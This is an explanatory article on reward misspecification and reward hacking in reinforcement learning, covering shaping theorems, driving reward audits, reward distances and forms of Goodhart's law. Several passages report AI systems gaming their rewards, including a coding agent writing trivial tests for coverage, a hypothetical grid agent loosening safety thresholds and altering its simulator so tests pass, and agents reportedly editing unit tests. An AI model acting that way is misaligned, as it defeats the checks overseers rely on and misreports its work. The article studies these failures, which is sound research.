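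Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual task throughout training. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function produced very poor agents at γ = 0.99 and good ones at γ = 0.8. A reward can score badly because it favours the wrong policy or because it makes the right policy slow to learn, and these scores don't separate the two. Either way, a designer who has found a good reward at one discount factor still knows little about how it will do at another.

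### Reward shaping

Designers reward hitting targets because an untrained boat almost never crosses the finishing line, so a reward only for finishing would give the learning algorithm almost nothing to learn from. Adding rewards for steps along the way is known as reward shaping. Krakovna and colleagues explain the CoastRunners boat's behavior as a shaping error, in which the points for targets were supposed to lead it round the course but changed which policy was best.

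In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, the agent gained reward by heading for the goal and lost none by heading the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected a reward each time it approached the goal and received no penalty when it moved away.

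In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle to a row of positions. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without a time limit the bicycle earns more reward by moving back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal.

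The cure is to charge for the way back. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, add the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each position and there is no discounting, a move forward gives a reward of 2 and a move back gives −4. Each round trip therefore totals −2, the same as before the designer added the potential.

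The reason this works in general is that the shaping rewards cancel along any path. Written out with their discounts, they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and all later ones each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For bounded potentials and γ below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

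In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy. They also proved that any other added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. In the boat race, the potential could be the number of course sections the boat has completed. Laps of the lagoon would leave that number unchanged, so they would bring no lasting gain.

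The size of the reward error at each step is a poor guide to the damage it does. It matters much more whether the errors cancel along a path or the agent can collect them repeatedly. Potential-based shaping can make the proxy differ enormously from the true reward at every step without changing the ranking of policies, because the errors cancel. But a bonus of just 1 for hitting a target can ruin a race if the agent can keep circling back to collect it instead of finishing.

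Cancellation can also be incomplete at the end of an episode. If a time limit stops the agent after H steps, a term γ^H Φ(s_H) is left over, and the agent gains by being in a state of high potential when time runs out. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes this term. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind the theorem.

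Potential-based shaping gives the agent a better starting guess. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms that learn an estimate of the return for each action, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting from estimates that already include the potential. Shaping therefore cannot repair a reward that was wrong to begin with.

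### A sensor that cannot see under the rug

A recent experiment separates the two problems. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) put a simulated cleaning robot in a 25-cell grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The true reward is 1 for each patch that reaches the bin. The proxy reward is any increase in the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor. Osei also used potential-based shaping, which was not supposed to add a flaw of its own, to help the robot navigate.

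After 500 training episodes on the proxy, the robot covered two patches and delivered none. The sensor read 23 out of a possible 24, and the true reward was 0. Covering has an advantage under this proxy because the sensor count rises as soon as the robot vacuums up a patch, so walking to the bin earns nothing by itself and only delays the next patch.

Unlike the boat, this robot cannot gain reward from the same error repeatedly. Without discounting, the increases in the count add up to the last reading minus the first, so the proxy can overstate the robot's work by at most 4, one for each patch. That error was still large enough to lose all the intended value, because the work was worth at most 4.

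Osei then trained a second robot with a penalty for covering dirt and for holding undelivered dirt at the end. It covered nothing and delivered two patches of the four, with the same final sensor reading of 23. Every patch that the sensor stops seeing has been delivered, covered or left in the robot, so in this environment

proxy total = true total + number of penalised events

and a hard limit on penalised events would guarantee that the true total falls short of the proxy total by no more than that limit.

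The guarantee is sound but of little use elsewhere. Anyone who can count the penalised events exactly can subtract them from the proxy to get the true reward, so the method assumes that the designer already knows every way to fool the sensor. The measured improvement is also hard to attribute to the penalty, because the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The results cover only one layout, and the figures don't quite agree. Equal final readings should mean equal proxy totals, but Osei reports totals of 2 and 3. The second robot also had one penalised event, so it was apparently still holding a patch of dirt, although the paper describes its policy as free of such behaviour.

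### How designers write rewards

Osei built the flaw on purpose, but such flaws also occur unintentionally in published reward functions for self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for information the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they had enough information to compare the total reward of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Practically anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher total.

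In an example from Knox's slides, a car receives 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing, a total of 3, while a parked car receives 0. Each reward looks reasonable, since progress is good and crashing is bad, but the totals absurdly favor the car that crashes. One of the published reward functions gives a car up to 1 point per step for speed, with the full point at 80 km/h, and deducts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at that speed offset the penalty for a crash.

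The two functions that ranked the journeys correctly had a less obvious fault: they favour driving even when the car crashes far too often. Any such reward function implies a crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. One function for crossing intersections gives +1 for a successful crossing and -10 for a collision. Ignoring a small time penalty, it favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even rates into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even the most cautious of the nine functions would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

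One practical argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that drives badly at first and is penalized heavily for each crash may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true weight as the driving improves. This seems right, because a temporary penalty helps the agent learn without permanently changing which driving counts as good. The lenient penalties are easier to defend given that all nine rewards were for simulators, and one was for a racing game, where a crash hardly matters.

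Knox and colleagues judged that at least 13 of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, rewarding ways of driving such as keeping to the centre of the lane, staying away from other cars or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with a separate statement of the true reward or an argument that the shaping was safe.

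People also make reward errors in tasks far simpler than driving, which involves passengers, pedestrians, fuel and the law. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for the hunger and thirst task and train the best agent they could within an hour. They had to choose only four numbers for the reward, and 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough. Still, 97 per cent added shaping, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of food and water.

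The participants thought aloud, which makes the cause fairly clear. At some point, 83 per cent of them rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, but only about 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1, and that being both was worst and gave it −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

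A rough calculation shows that the agent can earn more by standing at the water than by going to eat. In the worst layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, and then walks back hungry and thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Even this estimate is generous, because the agent will often get thirsty on the way to the food. Standing at the water earns close to 0.3 per step. The participant had ranked the four situations sensibly but, without noticing, had chosen values that steadily reward the agent for never eating.

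Knox's slides give an even simpler example of the same confusion, in which an agent in a grid should reach a goal as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per step until arrival is right, because the sum is the negative of the travel time. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal is wrong, even though it favors moving in the right direction, because the sum counts approaching steps. An agent can take more of those by repeatedly backing away and approaching again, without ever arriving.

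Designers usually find mistakes in a reward by trial and error. They write the reward, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the numbers. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. So had all eight of the driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. The method does catch gross failures, and Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers.

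A reward adjusted until one agent behaves well may depend on that agent's limitations. In Booth and colleagues' study, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. For 15 of them, a discarded reward did markedly better than the submitted one when the researchers tested both with standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000. The study covers one toy task and an hour's work, so the proportion may not carry over to professional projects, where people have more time but much harder rewards to write.

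Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for testing. If so, the final agent could find a policy, like circling the lagoon, that the test agents didn't train long enough to find.

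## What makes a proxy reward close enough

Suppose a designer saves three policies during one training run, with proxy returns of 1, 2 and 3 and intended values of 1, 3 and 2. The proxy looks reasonable overall, since its correlation with intended value is 0.5 and it ranks two of the three pairs correctly. But the last part of training raised the proxy return from 2 to 3 while lowering the intended value from 3 to 2, so a designer who sees only the proxy will keep the third policy even though the second is better.

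Researchers have proposed several formal tests of whether a proxy is close enough to prevent or limit such losses. Almost no proxy passes the strict tests, and proxies that pass the lenient ones can still lead to large losses.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

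U(π) < U(π′) and V(π) > V(π′)

A proxy is unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the intended value. This holds for any route training takes through the set. The proxy may still rate two policies as equal when the designer prefers one of them, so unhackability is slightly weaker than ranking all policies in the designer's order.

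"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where the designer values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns a reward of 1 each to the attic and the bedroom but nothing to the kitchen is unhackable over the eight combinations of rooms the robot can choose. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which the designer values more. Roughly, a proxy can omit details and remain unhackable as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single detail it includes.

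Even the proxy that covers two rooms can rank behaviors wrongly once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, earns an average of 0.5 a day under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore gives the first robot a higher score, even though its true reward is lower.

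Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.)

The reason is geometric. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which is a point in space, and together these points fill a solid shape with flat faces. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function has one direction within the shape along which its return rises fastest. Let u be this direction for the proxy and v the direction for the true reward, both scaled to length one, with an angle θ between them. Now take a small step along u − v from a point inside the shape:

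- The proxy return changes in proportion to u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ.
- The intended value changes in proportion to v · (u − v) = cos θ − 1.

If the angle θ between the two reward directions is not zero, the step raises the proxy return and lowers the intended value. The step ends at another point inside the shape, which is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the proxy is hackable. The argument fails only if the two directions coincide, so that both rewards rank policies the same way, or if one reward has no direction because its return is the same for every policy.

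Ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem only requires a set that contains all the policies close to some one policy. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, however narrow, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. They infer that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, will always be hackable with respect to a reward that captures broad human values.

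For any finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies or ten saved checkpoints, Skalse and colleagues find that some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. One can construct such a proxy by gradually rotating the true reward's direction until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, and the reward ranks no pair in the wrong order. In a small environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 possible strict orderings. Rewards can produce 12 of these orderings, and in each one exactly two of the six pairs of policies can tie without making the reward constant.

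*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line, because a linear function on a line can only rise, fall or stay constant. With two policies, for instance, a proxy that isn't constant either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The theorem guarantees only that a proxy exists, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot carry out the rotation.

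The same work extends the theory to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Even if the reward is right, errors in the model's predictions can make a worse policy look better. This is again practically unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the conditions that let a proxy reward avoid the problem on finite sets are not enough for a learned model. A weaker guarantee holds when the agent plans over a short enough horizon. If a worse policy then looks better, it is worse by less than a chosen tolerance.

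These theorems concern what could happen. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy within the set would raise the proxy return and lower the intended value, but a given training method may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy return and an enormous intended value. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but the possibility makes its reward hackable. And a reversal that lowers the intended value by a thousandth of a point counts as much as a disaster. Since nearly every proxy is hackable by this standard, the label gives a designer little information about any particular proxy, and the designer needs to know how wrong the proxy is.

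### Distances between reward functions

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because rescaling and potential-based shaping can change every reward value without changing the ranking of policies. The difference can also be tiny when two functions rank all policies in opposite orders, as with a reward function whose values are all near zero and its negative.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both scale and shaping. For rewards that may depend on the next state s′, the first step replaces r(s, a, s′) with

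r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. Any potential that someone has added to r cancels out. Raising the potential of s, for example, lowers the first term and raises −r(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

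Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of maximising the proxy. If π* is the best policy under the true reward r and π′ the best under the proxy, then

V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ 16 K ‖r‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared true rewards. K measures coverage. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a grid of 25 cells and four moves, that is 2,500, so the distance must be very small for the bound to be useful.

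The EPIC distance can nevertheless reveal differences between rewards that training would not. Gleave and colleagues use a small grid to compare two rewards that share a best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards favours a longer route away from a cliff. Someone who trained an agent on each reward without slips could conclude that the rewards were interchangeable, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

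Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, ‖r‖, rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve. Heavy shaping, for example, can make ‖r‖ huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return. A loss that is small relative to ‖r‖ might therefore still be a large share of the achievable value. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

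Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, which takes the environment into account. To compute one, first remove shaping and any difference that depends only on which next state happens to follow, as long as it leaves each action's expected reward unchanged. Then rescale both rewards to a standard size and measure the distance between them. The result is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike. In a given environment, there are also positive constants α and β such that:

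- If the proxy rates π′ at least as high as π, moving from π to π′ loses at most α × distance × (V_max − V_min), where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest achievable values.
- Some such move loses at least β × distance × (V_max − V_min).

A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues show that any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. Geometrically, these distances all measure the angle θ between the directions in which the two rewards increase.

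For the can-collecting robot, the angle between the reward without a rescue penalty and the true reward is about 123 degrees when all combinations of state and action are weighted equally. The two rewards are therefore closer to opposite than to identical, even though their correlation is 0.96 under the robot's base policy.

With a penalty of 1 instead of the correct 3, the angle is about 71 degrees. It is this large even though the proxy's best policy is the intended one, because STARC covers every possible change of policy, including changes that don't reach the best policy. For example, a robot that follows the intended policy most of the time and otherwise waits can earn 13.25 under both rewards. Switching it to constant searching leaves the proxy return at 13.25 but lowers the intended value to 8.75. That drop is nearly 90 per cent of the gap between the best and the worst policy.

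Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778, and a STARC distance built on the same kind of norm reached 0.856. In a continuous task with a robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a copy changed only by shaping was 0.90 instead of 0, and the estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates were in the right order but too inaccurate to provide a regret guarantee. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), EPIC also underperforms when the sample covers few of the possible transitions, because the missing ones distort the adjustment for shaping.

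All of these distances require a reference reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards, which are mostly benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest building one careful stand-in for the true reward and comparing it with reward models that are easier to produce. If a model is within 0.1 of the stand-in and the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, the model is within 0.15 of the true reward, but the designer still has to establish the 0.05.

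### Low error on the data, high regret

Developers who fit a reward model to human judgements usually test it on judgements they held back from training. The test error is an average over the data, and the optimised policy may often reach situations that are rare or absent in that data. A reward model with a tiny average error can therefore lead to a policy with high regret, a problem called error–regret mismatch.

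How bad this can get follows from the occupancy measure. Suppose the data come from a base distribution D, and the learned reward's average absolute error on them is ε. Suppose also that policy π spends at most K times as large a share of its time in any combination of state and action as the data do. Then its average error is at most Kε, and

|U(π) − V(π)| ≤ Kε/(1 − γ)

If each combination makes up at least a share p of the data, K is at most 1/p for every policy. The inequalities used earlier for a uniform error then limit the loss from maximising the learned reward to 2ε/(p(1 − γ)). So in a fixed environment with data on every possible combination, a small enough error guarantees low regret. When some combinations are rare, p is small, and the error must be proportionally smaller to give the same guarantee.

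For example, when the can-collecting robot's base policy searches on low charge one time in ten, the reward without a rescue penalty has an average error of about 0.05. Constant searching visits that situation about 14 times as often as it occurs in the data, and the formula limits the penalty this reward hides to 6.75, which is its actual value. If the base policy instead searches on low charge one time in a thousand, the average error falls to about 0.0005, and the proxy would look excellent in a test on held-back data. But K, the ratio of visits, rises by the same factor. Constant searching still maximises the proxy, and the loss is still the entire gap between the best policy and the worst.

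Gleave and colleagues designed a faulty reward of this kind, called Mirage, for a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward on data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two, then trained agents on it. The table compares Mirage with two of the rewards they learned from data.

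| Reward used in training | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's data, the measured distance between Mirage and the true reward is zero, within sampling noise. Yet Mirage produced a worse agent than either of the learned rewards. The mixed data reveal the fault because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it off the expert's path. This worked because the maze was small and Gleave and colleagues had placed the mirage themselves. A language model has so many possible outputs that no dataset comes close to covering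 them all.

Having data that cover what the optimised policy will do can prevent the mismatch. So can keeping the policy close to the data, which keeps K small. The second approach is more practical for large systems, but it gives up any improvement that lies far from ordinary behaviour.

### Errors that training never reaches

For language models, the usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better output higher. It has the same weakness as average error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ substantially from those the language model produces during training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy was related to the resulting policy's regret, but that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies with considerably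 different regret.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, when some of them do no damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy-gradient training, the standard method for language models, and sorted reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. In the simplest version of their setting, training changes the score that determines an output's probability at the rate

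probability of the output × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward)

A reward error on a very unlikely output is benign at first, because the output's low probability reduces the error's effect. An error that still leaves a bad output's reward below the current average is usually benign too, because training keeps making that output less likely.

Some errors in a proxy reward help training. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 0.01, a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 0.4, and a useless one worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.21. The initial push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Under the true reward, this is 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.008 for the excellent answer and 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.116 for the mediocre one, so training first favours the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues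 prove that it can stay stuck there for arbitrarily long. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01 and only the excellent answer gains probability. This proxy is hackable and ranks answers less accurately than the true reward, but it can be better to train on.

So how well a proxy works depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm as well as on how closely it resembles the true reward. The guarantee for errors on unlikely outputs holds only if the initial probability of those outputs is exponentially small in the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run might not be in a long one. The proofs also assume a single prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients. In experiments with language models, Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy for how harmful each mistake was. The adjusted scores typically predicted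 the outcome of training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A designer who can't meet the strict tests must rely on evidence about ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' test, a positive correlation under a base policy, also uses this kind of evidence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes their definition of hacking, a fall below the base policy's value, as less strict than the one based on reversals. The tests a designer can apply by judging sample behaviour have guarantees that depend on how far the trained policy moves from that behaviour.

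| Test | What it requires | What it guarantees | Can a designer check it without knowing the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | Error of at most ε in every state and for every action | Loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from maximising the proxy | No |
| Unhackable over all stochastic policies | The same ordering of all policies, or a constant reward | No rise in proxy return lowers intended value | No, but almost every proxy fails |
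| Unhackable over a finite set | No reversed pair in the set | The same, within the set | Yes, by judging each policy in a small set |
| EPIC distance | High correlation after removing shaping, with broad coverage | Limited regret for the policy that maximises the proxy | Only against a trusted stand-in |
| STARC distance | A small angle between the rewards in the given environment | Limited loss from any change of policy that the proxy favours | Only against a trusted stand-in |
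| Average error on data | Low average error under D | Low regret if the data cover what the optimised policy does | Yes, from numerical ratings of sampled behaviour |
| Ranking accuracy | Correct order in most sampled comparisons | Nothing by itself | Yes, from human comparisons |
| Correlation under a base policy | Positive correlation on ordinary behaviour | A lower limit on intended value if training penalises departures from the base policy | Roughly, from ratings of ordinary behaviour |

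## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

A designer who tests a proxy reward on ordinary behaviour learns how accurate it is when behaviour isn't selected for its score, but training does select for score. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and the more options training searches through, the larger the proxy errors it can find. Errors that average zero under the base distribution D therefore don't average zero over the behaviour that training selects.

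Suppose that an option's proxy return is its intended value plus an independent error, and that the value and the error each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). About one option in 430 has a proxy return of 4 or more. Since value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the proxy return on average, so an option with a proxy return of exactly 4 has an expected intended value of 2. That is well below its proxy return, but still much better than the expected value of a random option, which is 0.

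### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal, which often occur together. The example above is regressional, meaning that selecting for the proxy also selects for the error in it. This happens in reinforcement learning when a team tests a hundred trained policies on ten random episodes each and keeps the one with the best average. Part of the winning policy's lead is luck, so the policy will probably do worse in later episodes.

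*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the expected value given each score. In the normal example, that means halving every score, which corrects the designer's expectations but does not change the ranking, so the designer still picks the same option. The correction would change the choice only if some scores were noisier than others, for instance because the team tested some policies on fewer episodes.

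In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the system outside the situations in which the designer saw the proxy track the goal. The proxy then fails either because it was a simplification that worked only within the observed range, or because the world works differently outside that range. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maximises test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, by writing trivial tests that run the lines without checking their logic. Extremal failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

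The causal form of Goodhart's law arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A reward model fitted to human judgements may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

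Adversarial failures require another agent that has its own goals and acts on the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. This failure is adversarial rather than causal if the trained policy has its own goals, which we can't determine from the behaviour alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects from its findings because its models were too weak to produce them. That is less reassuring now that, as Marklund and colleagues note, agents have reportedly modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

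### What independent errors can do

In the normal example, the correlation between proxy return and intended value falls from 0.71 across all options to 0.30 within the top 1 per cent and 0.19 within the top millionth. The proxy becomes a poor guide for choosing among the top options, but their average intended value keeps rising, from 1.9 in the top 1 per cent to 3.5 in the top millionth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors the correlation always shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.

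The effect of stronger optimisation depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. For example, a second proxy might be exactly right for 999 options in 1,000. For the remaining option, a glitch adds a random number between −20 and 20 to the score, whatever the option's intended value.

| Proxy return | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, rare glitches |
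|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

An intended value of 6 or more occurs about once in a billion options, so glitches outnumber genuine scores near 6 by about 4,000 to one. An option with that score is almost certainly a random one with a glitch, so its expected value is no better than average. Yet across all options, the glitchy proxy correlates better with intended value than the other proxy does, at 0.94 compared with 0.71. A designer who chose the proxy with the higher correlation on ordinary behaviour would pick the one that fails under strong selection.

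The glitches in this example have a maximum size. Power-law errors, where the chance of an error above x shrinks only like a power of 1/x, have no maximum. If the intended value is normally distributed, its expected level under such errors falls back towards the average as the score goes to infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the intended value, the correlation between score and intended value can become negative among the top scorers. In an intermediate case, where the intended value is bounded and the errors are exponentially distributed, the expected intended value of the top scorers rises to a plateau.

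They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit would be the top 14 per cent, and selecting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a useful warning, but it can be far too strict. For the glitchy proxy, it puts the limit at the top 37 per cent, although the average intended value of the selected options keeps rising until about the top 0.4 per cent. Correlation alone can't determine a safe stopping point, because it contains too little information about the tail.

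When errors in the score are independent of intended value, selecting harder can give worse results than stopping earlier, but keeping only the options above some score can't be worse on average than not selecting at all. An option with higher intended value needs less luck to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to be selected. This holds for any error distribution, even a heavy-tailed one.

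The guarantee fails when the errors depend on the intended value. Suppose half of all plans are careful ones worth 0, which the proxy overrates or underrates by 1 with equal probability. The other half are reckless plans worth −10. The proxy scores nearly all of these correctly, but it overrates one in 800 by 20 and underrates another one in 800 by the same amount. In both groups, the errors average zero and have a variance of 1, and the overall correlation between proxy return and intended value is 0.98. Keeping the top-scoring half of the plans removes nearly all of the reckless ones. But the best careful plan scores 1 and an overrated reckless plan scores 10, so an agent that searches through enough plans will choose one worth −10, which is worse than the average of −5 for a random plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, also with errors of mean zero and the same variance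 at every level of the goal, in which the expected value of the top scorers falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

### What the reward leaves out

Many reward errors aren't random, because the designer has left out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on a limited resource. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of those attributes.

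The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and intended value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with a chronological feed that has low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

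| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy return | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the proxy also raises the intended value, because large gains in revenue and engagement outweigh small losses of diversity and well-being. Past the halfway point, gains of the same size require increasingly large losses. The last step raises the proxy return by 0.14 but lowers the intended value by nearly 2, leaving the system worse than the feed it replaced.

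The example involves no noise, and a better optimiser would only reach the last row sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The damage depends on how low the attributes can go, and in this example a floor of zero limits it. Their main theorem is that if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the intended value below any given level.

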